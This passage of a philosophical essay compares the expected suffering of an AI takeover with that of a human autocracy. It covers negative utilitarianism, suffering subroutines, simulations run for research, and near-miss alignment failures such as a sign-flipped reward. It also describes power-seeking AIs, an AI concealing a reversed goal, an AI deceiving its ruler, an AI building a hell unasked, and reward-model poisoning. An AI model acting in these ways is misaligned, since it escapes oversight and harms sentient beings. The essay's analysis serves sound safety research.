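Risk aversion gives the tail more weight. One risk-averse rule starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds the improvement a better outcome would bring, multiplied by the square of its probability. On this rule, a 0.2% chance of a sadistic autocrat is enough for a tie. Pettigrew (2024), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses risk aversion to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future and improve the lives in it. Someone who values future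 happiness could still rank early extinction above survival if they gave the worst futures enough extra weight. Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction, and a risk-averse longtermist could instead try to make the worst futures less likely.

A more practical problem is that nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few tenths of a percentage point. History helps only a little, because a few wars may account for most war deaths, and if tyranny follows the same pattern, not having seen the worst case yet is weak evidence that it is improbable. It seems reasonable to give a 1% chance of a sadistic ruler full weight if there is good evidence for it. But if the ranking depends on whether the chance is 0.3% or 0.5%, the comparison is undecided.

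### The lifeless universe

If an AI takeover ended all sentient life, Ha and Sa would both be zero from then on. Autocracy would then rank higher only if Hh were greater than kSh. If the autocracy produced 30 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, k would have to be below 10. On the strict view, an autocracy could at best tie, and only if it involved no suffering.

Killing everyone could itself cause terrible suffering. If eight billion people suffered for a week, the total would be about 150 million years of suffering. An autocracy in which a million people suffered just as intensely would pass that total in about 150 years. The way people died would matter enormously to them, but it would hardly affect the ranking over a very long future.

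Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. Others also count the loss of everything the future would have contained. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only the death of everyone ends human history. On the strict view, the death of the last 1% also makes a large difference, but for the better, if their descendants would have suffered.

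Human extinction alone would not make the universe lifeless, because wild animals could go on suffering even if the AI built no sentient machines. Some authors define humanity broadly enough to include any intelligent life originating on Earth. On that definition, an AI that killed everyone and carried on alone might not have caused "human extinction".

An empty universe is only one possible result of an AI takeover, so its effect on the ranking depends on how likely it is. In the second row of the table, the AI causes 5 units of suffering and the autocrat 3. If AI takeovers that didn't leave the universe lifeless still caused 5 units, more than 40% of takeovers would have to leave it lifeless for AI takeover to have the lower expected suffering. If they caused 50 units, that share would have to exceed 94%.

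### The world-destruction objection

Many philosophers think a theory that ranks an empty universe so highly must be wrong. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People would otherwise suffer at least a little before they died of natural causes, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and under negative utilitarianism the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought we would rightly call this wicked. Ingemar Hedenius had made a similar argument in Swedish three years earlier, against his own moral theory.

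Smart was responding to Karl Popper, who also held a principle against tyranny. Smart doubted that this principle would forbid the ruler to act. He reasoned that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if the world were destroyed. If the principle instead stands independently of suffering, it conflicts with the duty to minimise suffering, and Smart thought that anyone who took that duty seriously would have to put minimising suffering first.

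Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has a similar implication. On that view, it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, even if the world were already a paradise. Dale Jamieson discussed a version of this objection in 1984, but philosophers have rarely mentioned it since. It also applies to AI takeover. The AI in the third row of the table might have killed every human to make room for its 40 units of happiness, and its future would still rank higher on the total view. Knutsson concludes that the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to the negative kind, though this doesn't defend negative utilitarianism against someone who rejects both.

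Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. People put down injured animals to end their pain, and a police officer may shoot someone who is about to commit murder. He finds it much harder to justify killing people to create more happiness. But the injured animal's own life has become unbearable and the would-be murderer is a threat to others, while most of the ruler's victims in Smart's example would want to live and are not attacking anyone.

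Another reply is that destroying humanity would be unlikely to minimise suffering in practice. Wild animals might become more numerous, and humans could no longer help them or reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe. New sentient beings could evolve even if all life on Earth had ended. Knutsson adds that extinction caused by AI would be more likely than other kinds to lead to vast numbers of new sentient beings beyond Earth. But extinction by other causes could stop humans from spreading suffering through space, and he doesn't claim to know how these considerations balance out. Even if the reply is right about the real world, it doesn't affect Smart's example, where we can assume no further suffering would follow.

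Some utilitarians say that people do the most good by following firm rules, such as a rule against killing, rather than by calculating the results of each act. Knutsson doesn't think this answers the objection to either kind of utilitarianism. Under either kind, killing everyone would still be right if it had the best results, whatever rules people had learned to follow.

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid a duty to end all sentient life by basing his theory of value on needs instead of pleasure and pain. Someone who ranks outcomes by −S can also avoid this duty by accepting a right not to be killed.

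### Whether human survival reduces suffering

If a populated future ranks below an empty one, preventing human extinction might be bad from a suffering-focused point of view. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that preventing extinction would be good in expectation. They expect humanity's descendants to care about the welfare of sentient beings and have the technology to promote it. For readers who prioritise suffering, they add that another civilisation might settle space if humans died out and cause more suffering, and that surviving humans might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Their conclusion concerns extinction from causes other than AI, so it doesn't compare an autocrat with an AI ruler.

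Pilz, Bergman and colleagues describe reasons why preventing extinction could be negative in expectation. One source of doubt is how much suffering the happiness of humanity's descendants can outweigh. On the total view, enough lives that are barely worth living can outweigh any number of lives of pure suffering. A world containing both groups could then rank above a paradise where everyone is very happy, which Gustaf Arrhenius called the very repugnant conclusion. Requiring more happiness to offset each unit of suffering doesn't avoid this conclusion, but lexical and strict views do. On those views, even a mostly happy future can be worse than none if many of its inhabitants suffer badly.

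The argument about other civilisations depends on two unknown numbers. Let p be the probability that someone else settles space if humans die out, and let x be how many times worse their settlement would be than ours. Human survival then reduces expected suffering only if px is greater than 1. If p is 10%, the others would have to cause more than ten times as much suffering. If they arrived millions or billions of years later, as they might, less of space would be within reach and x would have to be higher still. Humans are the only technological civilisation we have observed, so there is very little evidence for any value of x.

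Brauner and Grosse-Holz also estimate how much suffering humans might relieve elsewhere. They assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic goals that we would endorse on reflection as on goals directly opposed to them. If the ratio were 10 to 1 and the rest of the estimate stayed the same, the harm humans cause would outweigh the suffering they relieve. The right ratio depends partly on whether spreading life counts as helping, since it can also create many beings who suffer.

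Human survival might also reduce wild animals' suffering, because humans could improve their lives or limit how many are born into bad ones. But humans could take wildlife into space. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals would add as much expected suffering as all the wild animals on Earth experience over the same period. Simulated animals would have the same effect if they could suffer as much.

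Even someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight may have doubts about the future. Many people think that a very good life requires several things, such as friendship, knowledge and real contact with the world, while agony is terrible on its own. Thomas Hurka suggests that a world of intense, mindless pleasure would be good but not very good, whereas a world of intense physical pain would be vastly worse than nothing. If the AI in the third row of the table produced mainly mindless pleasure, we might count its happiness as 20 units instead of 40. Autocracy would then have more happiness and less suffering, so it would rank higher at every exchange rate.

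If autocracies tend to cause more suffering than other human futures, the case for human survival is weaker when an autocrat is in charge. That still wouldn't make AI takeover the better outcome, because an AI could fill the same space with minds that suffer more.

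## Suffering under a misaligned AI

An AI could cause suffering on a huge scale without being cruel, if its goal requires a great deal of labour, computing or research and it doesn't care how any of this feels to the minds involved. Sotala and Gloor think such an AI could cause far more suffering than an advanced human civilisation, whose members would have some interest in helping each other. They were comparing it with human civilisation in general, though, and an autocrat might be much less helpful.

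### From a goal to a population of minds

The argument is that an AI in control of the world would gather matter and energy, because having more of them would help it achieve almost any goal. It would turn them into machines that work and think. Some of those machines would be sentient, and some of the sentient ones would suffer. The AI would let them suffer because preventing it would use up resources without advancing its goal. The AI itself need not be conscious for this to happen.

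Many people doubt that AIs will seek power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that nobody can be very sure either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Her uncertainty matters less here, because the comparison assumes that an AI has already taken over. But that AI might not expand further. If it took over only to keep people from switching it off, it could have little use for other galaxies, though more resources would still make it safer from rivals.

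Some goals might even favour a smaller world. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* gives the example of an AI that wants to eliminate cancer. If alignment fails, he would much rather get an AI that minimises something than one that maximises something. He guesses that minimisers are less common but doesn't know by how much.

An AI that does expand will need workers and thinkers. Tomasik imagines robot assistants of many shapes, virtual scientists studying physics and chemistry, and digital engineers planning the settlement of the solar system. He points out that later inventions would still take a lot of mental work by AIs even if, as I. J. Good wrote in 1965, the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make. The need for this work is probably the safest step in the argument. It is much less certain whether any of the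 AIs doing it would be sentient.

The last step depends on the AI's indifference to suffering. Humans evolved to feel empathy partly because they depended on each other, and Sotala and Gloor see no similar reason for an AI that rules alone to feel any. But indifference can also lead to less suffering. An indifferent AI will build whichever kind of worker uses less energy, even if the difference is only 0.1%, whether or not that worker feels pain. Ben West has made a similar point about people, calling them "not evil, just lazy". They might give up factory farming, for example, if growing meat from cells became cheaper. An indifferent AI's choices would therefore depend largely on engineering facts that nobody knows yet.

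If each of the last three steps had a 50% chance, given the earlier steps, one in eight expanding AIs would cause suffering in this way. That would account for most of the expected suffering under AI takeover, because the number of minds could be so large.

### Sentient workers

In programming, a subroutine is a piece of code that performs one task within a larger program. *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, an essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, uses "suffering subroutine" for any part of a larger system that arguably suffers, especially one too simple to speak up for itself. Both a worker robot and a small process inside its software could count.

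Sotala and Gloor argue from evolution that an AI might create workers that suffer. Pain makes an animal pull away from whatever is hurting it and avoid it next time. Since pain evolved, it may be the simplest way to get this behaviour, and an AI looking for the most efficient worker might use it too. The argument is suggestive, but evolution could only modify existing animals in small steps, while an AI could design its workers from scratch, perhaps without pain. A robot vacuum cleaner already backs away from the top of a staircase and, as far as anyone knows, feels no fear.

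Fixed responses like this suit predictable jobs, unlike building factories on unfamiliar planets. Tomasik thinks that robots using roughly the same algorithms as animals to find their way and avoid danger could plausibly feel something like stress or fear. He cites Alvarado and colleagues, who argued in 2002 that emotion may be central to intelligence, and Daniel Dennett, who thought that a robot acting in real time would benefit from artificial emotions. Their evidence comes mostly from humans, in whom thought and emotion evolved together, so it doesn't show that a machine needs both.

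Switching off physical pain might not be enough to prevent suffering. Tomasik imagines a robot that no longer minds losing its head in battle but is extremely distressed that its death will set back the AI's plans. An AI could try to avoid this by building workers that don't care whether its plans succeed, but they might then be less resourceful when something went wrong.

Workers might also have little happiness to offset their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI running a command economy might have a use for workers' specific responses but not for their friendships. If so, S would be high and H close to zero, and even the total view would rank such a future below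 an empty universe.

A mind can also be motivated without suffering. David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", always feeling good but feeling better when things go well. The difference between good and better might guide a worker as effectively as the difference between pain and relief. An indifferent AI would have no moral reason to choose this design and no reason to avoid it.

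Even an AI that wanted to create happiness could use suffering workers. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI with classical utilitarian goals that accepts Nick Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. If painless robots took an extra year to develop, the AI might send robots that suffer instead. That choice could be right on the total view if enough happy lives followed, but it would still be wrong on a strict suffering-focused view.

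The smallest subroutines are harder to assess. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that even news reporting and automated stock trading might be somewhat conscious. Part of a brain or computer could also have experiences that the rest of the system can't detect. Reducing Suffering gives the example of an operating system that closes a program before it has finished. In a very thin sense, the program "wanted" to finish. If 20 programs write to the same part of a disk one after another, you could say that 19 had their wishes frustrated when their data was overwritten, or that all 20 wanted something to be on the disk and got it.

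Tomasik hasn't decided how much such processes matter. If they matter a lot, the amount of computing in a future would predict its suffering better than its ruler's kindness would. He thinks a human utopia could then contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because simulating happy human brains takes more complex processes than running a factory. The same reasoning would apply to an autocrat who filled his realm with simulated people.

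### Whether efficient machines would be conscious

The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that a superintelligence might do away with consciousness because consciousness is inefficient. In a 2016 passage that Tomasik quotes, she notes that only a small part of human mental processing is conscious, and that consciousness accompanies new tasks that need attention. An experienced driver on a familiar road, for example, can think about something else. A superintelligence would be an expert in everything, so it might handle almost all its work without consciousness.

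Tomasik disagrees with Schneider that a superintelligence could search vast databases unconsciously, comparing such a search to a conscious brain drawing on many of its regions to answer a question. He is more sympathetic to her general point. Building paperclip factories on many different planets would take flexible intelligence, but running them might not. A finished factory could consist of simple machines repeating fixed steps, with few accidents and none of the hunger, conflict or predation that cause much of animals' suffering. Nanotechnology might make the steps simpler still. A few intelligent robots would supervise, and perhaps a few planets' worth of computers would work on science and strategy.

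This is a strong argument against expecting a galaxy full of miserable factory workers. It is weaker for the supervisors and scientists, who have to deal with new situations. It is also more about consciousness in learning than about pain. An expert cook can chop onions without thinking about it but still feels a burn, because pain interrupts routine when something goes wrong. A machine might need a similar interruption, but a signal it doesn't feel could be enough.

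Learning may also require less suffering in a machine than in an animal. Every animal has to learn from its own mistakes, but an AI could train one worker and copy it a billion times. If only the training hurt, a billion workers would involve no more suffering than one. Copying would reduce suffering much less if each copy had to keep learning on its own planet, or if training meant running millions of workers in parallel and deleting those that failed. A takeover by several rival AIs might involve more learning than a takeover by one, because each would have to keep track of what the others were doing.

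Even a mostly unconscious civilisation could contain enormous suffering. If a star can support 10^25 minds and the AI uses one millionth of that capacity for sentient ones, that is still 10^19 sentient minds, over a billion times the present human population. But the ranking also depends on how many minds would suffer under an autocrat. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no use for minds except as tools, while people want minds for company, entertainment and posterity. Schneider's argument therefore gives some support to AI takeover if only suffering counts, and much less if happiness also has significant weight.

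Tomasik notes an exception for AIs that value something complex, such as endless variety. Their civilisations would never settle into a routine, and might contain far more sentience than a paperclip maximiser's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which trillions of artificial minds work in terrible conditions because the efficient solution involves suffering, though whether it would is still an open question.

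### Simulations run for research

An AI might simulate sentient beings to learn from them. Bostrom calls harming such beings "mindcrime". Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI could simulate humans to predict their behaviour, or rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligence arises and whether it should expect to meet other civilisations. A faithful rerun would repeat hundreds of millions of years of animals starving, falling ill and eating each other. If the simulated animals could feel, one rerun would contain about as much suffering as there has been on Earth so far, and a few thousand would be an s-risk even by the older definition.

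Computing power limits how faithful the simulations could be. Tomasik points out that simulating how a single protein folds takes a supercomputer made of vastly more atoms than the protein, and the simulation runs far more slowly than the real process. Simulating every physical detail of a planet would probably take a computer at least as large as the planet. At that level of detail, an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds, and simulating that many would use all of its planets.

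It would therefore have to simplify, perhaps by modeling oceans and weather roughly and using most of its computing power on living cells or brains. Tomasik thinks rough models could be enough to learn how planets tend to develop, since ecologists already study ecosystems this way. A rough model can represent a herd of antelope as a single number, so it contains no individuals who could suffer. But the mathematician Stephen Wolfram has argued that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. If brains are like this, an AI predicting how an individual would react might have to reproduce most of what goes on in that individual's brain, including the processes that make suffering possible.

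Research may also come to an end. An AI that wants paperclips has to keep its factories running, but it has no reason to keep studying how often intelligence evolves once it knows the answer. However, an AI that cares only about its goal might never be sure that it has learned enough. Tomasik imagines one that spends all its resources studying physics in case it finds a way to achieve astronomically more. Most such research would hurt nobody, but a few questions might require astronomical numbers of painful simulations. He guesses that under a typical rogue AI, research would cause more suffering than labour, though he describes his estimates as made up.

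### Experiments on living beings

An AI that destroyed most life on Earth might first collect specimens and keep some alive to experiment on, and it would have no particular reason to use anaesthetics. Tomasik also suggests that, because living things are so hard to simulate in full detail, an AI might recreate the temperature and chemistry of other planets in laboratories to see whether life emerges.

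We can be much more confident that animals, at least vertebrates, can suffer than that digital minds can. But animals take up space, need food and breed slowly, so experiments on them could not easily reach the scale of digital minds. Experimenting on as many animals each year as people now kill for meat would be appalling, but it would add little to the total if the AI also ran far more digital minds that could suffer. Experiments on living beings matter most to the ranking if machines can't suffer, because they may then account for most of the suffering an AI causes after the takeover.

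### Near misses

Very few of the goals an AI could have involve people, happiness or life, so an AI with a random goal would create minds only if they were useful to it. Human values do include these things, so an AI that has almost acquired human values may fill the universe with minds for their own sake. If it gets a detail of those values wrong, those minds may live in terrible conditions. Bostrom calls this "flawed realization".

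Tomasik gives the example of designers who want their AI to create vast numbers of simulated human lives. To save computing power, the AI leaves out some of the detail. The simulated people are not quite like biological ones, and their surroundings are strange to them, so some develop mental disorders or go mad. The AI does not correct this, because the simulations still meet its definition of human lives. A paperclip maximiser has almost no chance of making this mistake, because its goal is not to create human lives.

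Gloor describes a similar failure with the goal "make maximally many happy minds". If the designers don't fully understand what makes a mind happy, the AI might create as many minds as it can in conditions that don't reliably produce happiness, and some of them might suffer some or all of the time. The word "maximally" makes the error worse because the AI would use every available resource to repeat it.

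Sotala and Gloor also worry that an AI trying to work out human values could put the wrong ones ahead of avoiding pain. It could give too much weight to the enjoyment of cruelty, or to attitudes like those of some people in Victorian London, who opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "improper" sexual dreams.

If these examples are right, the danger is greatest when alignment has partly succeeded. Tomasik thinks the risk is close to zero for an AI with random goals and low for one that humans still control, because they could notice the problem and fix it. He thinks it is highest when researchers know enough to give an AI roughly human goals but not enough to stay in control. According to an essay on near misses from Reducing Suffering, promoting your values more effectively can sometimes make the future worse by those same values. Gloor expects most failures of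 this kind to cause no more suffering than a typical AI takeover, but a few unlucky ones to cause far more.

The simplest near miss is a reversed sign. An AI might contain a measure V of how good the world is by human standards. Sotala and Gloor report Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that a small, perhaps accidental change could make such an AI maximise −V. Yudkowsky proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that it would lack the information needed to identify states worse than death.

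A small-scale reversal took place at OpenAI in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes training a language model to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People chose the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward for the first model. The researchers also penalized the first model for drifting too far from natural language.

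A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the model for text that people would dislike. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

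A forum post, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, asks whether this incident should make people more worried about the very worst outcomes. Its writer had thought these would require a "negative miracle". The incident does show that one mistake can turn a system towards what people rate worst while leaving its abilities intact. But the researchers saw the problem as soon as they looked. A reversed AI could take over the world only if the reversal happened late, or if the AI hid it.

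Reversing an AI's goal also doesn't always make it cause suffering. If the original goal scores each happy mind as +1 and each miserable one as −1, the reversed AI will create as many miserable minds as it can. If the original goal scores miserable minds as 0, the same as no mind at all, the reversed AI has no reason to create anyone. So how bad a reversal would be depends on whether the original goal treated misery as worse than nonexistence, which is close to Yudkowsky's point.

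Bad training data can cause a reversal too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an experiment in which a state-of-the-art reward model, which supplies the scores in preference training, was trained further on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain. Its preferences reversed in seven other domains as well, and more completely than when the same data were used to train the underlying language model. A narrow fault could evidently spread widely, but the data in this experiment were harmful by design, and a developer who tested the model in the other domains would have noticed the change.

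### AIs trained on human text

Most of these arguments date from the 2010s, when people often pictured an advanced AI as a powerful planner with a goal its programmers had written down. Even then, Tomasik called the paperclip maximiser almost certainly too simplistic, since an AI might not be a unified agent with one precise goal. Today's leading AI systems learn from vast amounts of human text before developers train them to be helpful. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* points out that language models represent words in ways that capture much of their meaning, and suggests that such systems may not work like the older planners.

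The text an AI learns from can affect how it behaves later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that changing what the training data said about AI could cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. This is evidence that such a model's goals would not be random, though a test is very different from a situation in which an AI controls the world.

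Training on human text makes near misses more likely. On the older picture, an AI's goals would come close to human values only if alignment had partly worked, but this training gives a system human concerns from the start. Its final goals seem more likely to involve people, conversation or praise than something like paperclips. For example, an AI that learned to seek users' approval might simulate as many approving users as possible. Those simulated users might be content, or they might be humanlike enough to be lonely. Yudkowsky's safeguard would also be hard to apply, since a model trained on descriptions of torture already has detailed information about states worse than death.

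Some near misses become less likely, however. An AI that understands people well would probably recognise that its simulated humans were going mad. It would help them only if it cared about their condition as well as their number, but human text also contains a great deal of compassion, which the AI might learn. Very little compassion might prevent most of the suffering among the AI's workers, if painless workers needed only slightly more resources.

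The net effect depends on how common the worst near misses are. Suppose a takeover by an AI with random goals causes 5 units of suffering, while a takeover by an AI trained on human text usually causes 2 units but causes 1,000 in a near miss. The expected suffering is then equal if about one in 330 takeovers by the text-trained AI is a near miss. Nobody can estimate that share nearly precisely enough to tell which kind of takeover is worse in expectation. Developers also train their systems by trial and error on tasks such as programming, which could produce goals that have little to do with human concerns and make these systems more like the AI with random goals.

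An AI could also learn human values accurately and still cause suffering, because those values neglect many of the beings who suffer. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* treats uncontrolled AI with such values as an overlooked category of risk. If an AI took over the world and regarded its digital workers as most people now regard farmed animals, those workers might fare no better than under an indifferent autocrat.

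## Suffering under a human ruler

An autocrat could neglect his digital workers just as an indifferent AI could. He could also make others suffer because he enjoys their pain or believes his enemies deserve it, motives that a paperclip maximiser would never have. But most people feel some compassion, care what others think of them and can change their minds. These traits might make a human ruler milder than an AI with random goals, if they survive unchecked power.

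### Cruelty

Psychologists call four personality traits the "dark tetrad". Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own gain. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous, bold and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists take pleasure in others' suffering. All four traits come in degrees, and mild forms are common. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) call people "malevolent" if they have at least some of these traits to a very high degree. They argue that such people could cause s-risks if they controlled advanced AI.

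Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. After the 1944 attempt on Hitler's life, his men hanged the plotters with piano wire on his instructions and filmed their deaths. Albert Speer, one of his ministers, recalled that Hitler loved the film and watched it over and over.

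No popular uprising removed any of these three. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that Althaus also worked on, points out that foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. An autocrat who controlled the whole world and could upload his mind would face neither invasion nor death. Althaus and Baumann conclude that nobody would be left to restrain his sadism.

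They are more cautious about what history shows. The most malevolent autocrats seem to have presided over the most harm, but historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did terrible things and overlook them in leaders who did good. The personality of someone long dead is also hard to judge. Even if the correlation is real, political instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better. The two also list rulers who came to power in fairly autocratic systems and enacted relatively beneficial policies, including Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius. These examples show that one-man rule doesn't have to be cruel, though none of these rulers had the power that an autocrat with obedient AI would have.

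It's also unclear how much of the killing under Hitler, Stalin and Mao was due to sadism. The clearest stories of sadism involve few victims, and millions of other people died because of ideology, war or political control. A ruler who tortures for pleasure might be satisfied with relatively few victims even if he could have any number.

Suppose a sadistic autocrat keeps a billion simulated people in agony, while an indifferent one runs 10^19 sentient workers, 1% of whom suffer at a thousandth of that intensity. On the strict view, the indifferent ruler's future is 100,000 times worse. On a lexical threshold view, the sadist's future is worse, because only his victims suffer beyond the threshold.

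However, a sadist's demands might grow. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on measuring dark traits, mentions a suggestion that sadism may be addictive, though nobody appears to have studied this directly. It also cites experiments indicating that sadists care whether the victim really suffers. If that's right, an AI could satisfy a sadistic ruler with convincing simulations that feel nothing only if it deceived him.

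### How common these traits are

*What is malevolence?* puts the prevalence of psychopathy and of narcissistic personality disorder at about 2% or more each. About 3% of people who have taken the surveys at DarkFactor.org, which measures dark traits, gave sets of answers that the essay describes as concerning in someone with influence over advanced AI. In a study of more than 37,000 people, over 16% agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant suffering with them.

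In the earlier example with invented numbers, one sadistic autocrat in 250 was enough to equal the expected suffering from an AI takeover. A few per cent is well above that, but the figures aren't directly comparable. A psychopath need not be a sadist, and most sadists might never want anything as extreme as the example assumed. People who seek out a test of their dark traits may also be unusual, and someone who would like to make "some people" suffer may have only one person in mind.

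The figures could also be too low for rulers. Althaus and Baumann suggest that dark traits may be more common among business, military and political leaders, since people with these traits often crave power and some of the traits may help them get it. They add that the most dangerous people tend to go undiagnosed. A callous person with good self-control can lie on a questionnaire, has no reason to see a therapist, and seldom ends up in prison, where much of the research on psychopathy takes place.

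### Fanaticism

People can be cruel without having a cruel personality. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Many are sincere and would die for their cause, whereas malevolent people usually act out of self-interest. Leaders of fanatical movements tend to be both fanatical and malevolent.

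The essay lists 116 events of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68% of the 266 million total deaths. Fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten. The exceptions are the Congo under Leopold II, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War. Among the larger events, fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million deaths and non-fanatical actors for 40 million.

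The essay's writers say that they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are debatable. Their exclusions matter more for a ranking by suffering. They counted only intentional killing, so they left out the famine during Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, and famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million. Together, these famines killed more people than all the non-fanatical violence in the breakdown. The count also leaves out animals. It is therefore good evidence that fanatics kill on purpose more than others do, but it can't show whether malice or neglect causes more suffering.

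The writers focus on intentional harm because they expect it to matter more as technology improves. Famine and disease have declined, and a civilisation with very advanced technology could prevent almost any harm it wanted to prevent. Its rulers' ultimate goals would then determine what happens. This argument is convincing for famine, which would happen under an autocrat with advanced AI only if he allowed it, but less convincing for suffering that he never notices or doesn't recognise as suffering.

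### Punishment without end

Retributivists think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people have some retributive intuitions, but they want to punish only serious wrongdoers, and not forever. Fanaticism can remove both limits. Fanatics who believe that everyone who rejects the true faith or the party line is evil may conclude that most of humanity deserves punishment and that no punishment is too severe.

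*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how widespread such attitudes are. It analysed the 1,084 who remained after excluding people who failed attention checks, admitted to dishonest answers or contradicted themselves badly. Three statements in the survey proposed endless, extreme punishment, one of them by creating hell if it doesn't exist. Respondents also said how long the most evil people should endure unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserves such pain for ever.

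The main results cover only people who agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" for the duration and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless, unbearable pain for the deserving | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

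More than half of the participants said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. Support for creating hell correlated weakly with sadism (0.25, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and slightly more strongly with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

These answers are alarming but not very reliable. The participants came from online panels, and people paid per survey may click through quickly. Someone who reads "evil people" and "punish" may agree just to express disapproval. In Pakistan, only 13% of participants met the criteria for inclusion. Of those, 51% wanted to create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only about 10.5% also said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. A stricter selection of 748 participants from all six countries gave similar but somewhat less punitive results.

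Few of those who agreed would build a hell if they had to plan it and watch it operate. But the writers point out that with a powerful enough AI, carrying out a wish might take no more effort than answering a survey, because the person would only have to tell the AI what they want.

They suggest that a religious ruler might want to make scripture literally true, including what it says about the damned. They know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and most believers would consider it blasphemous to take over God's judgment. Many Christians also believe that everyone will eventually be saved, or that the damned cease to exist. The danger is therefore a ruler who misreads his religion or uses it to excuse his own sadism. A secular ruler could also build a hell for "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries".

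An AI that is too eager to please might even build a hell without being asked, for example because the autocrat believes that the blessed can see the damned from paradise. This would be an alignment failure under a human ruler, so the AI and the autocrat would each have partly caused the suffering.

If a ruler punished 1% of the people alive today for a million years, the 80 million victims would suffer a combined 80 trillion years of unbearable pain. This would be decisive on many threshold views, but on the strict view it could still be a small part of the total suffering in a future with 10^19 sentient minds.

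A fanatic is more likely than a sadist to keep adding victims, because a sadist who wants only pleasure might be content with a galaxy or two, while a fanatic who thinks punishing evil is a duty may want to do it everywhere. Members of a ruling group might also compete to prove their loyalty by calling for harsher punishments and finding new enemies, as happened during the Terror in the French Revolution. The essay calls this a purity spiral and describes its most extreme versions as far-fetched.

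It concludes that the worst futures may come from fanatics using AI that obeys them, rather than from misaligned AI. This comes unusually close to comparing human autocracy with AI takeover, but it covers only the worst outcomes. Someone could accept it and still think a typical autocracy would contain less suffering than a typical takeover.

### Indifference to animals and digital minds

Factory farming is the obvious precedent for the suffering that an indifferent autocrat could cause, because people who wouldn't hurt an animal themselves pay for others to do it.

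In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret uses this precedent to criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, a superintelligent AI would do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would consider animals and digital minds only as much as humans cared about them after this reflection. Moret compares CEV with a version that directly includes the interests of all sentient beings. Neither side of this comparison is an AI takeover, but one of his examples is close to human autocracy.

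Moret imagines an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the head of the company that built it. That person might turn out to care about everyone, but most of us would find the risk to the rest of humanity unacceptable. Moret argues that animals and digital minds face a greater risk under CEV. People tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, so any group of humans would probably care more about other humans than humanity would care about other species. We would be even more worried about an AI that followed only the company head's wishes if he had already treated everyone else the way people treat farmed animals.

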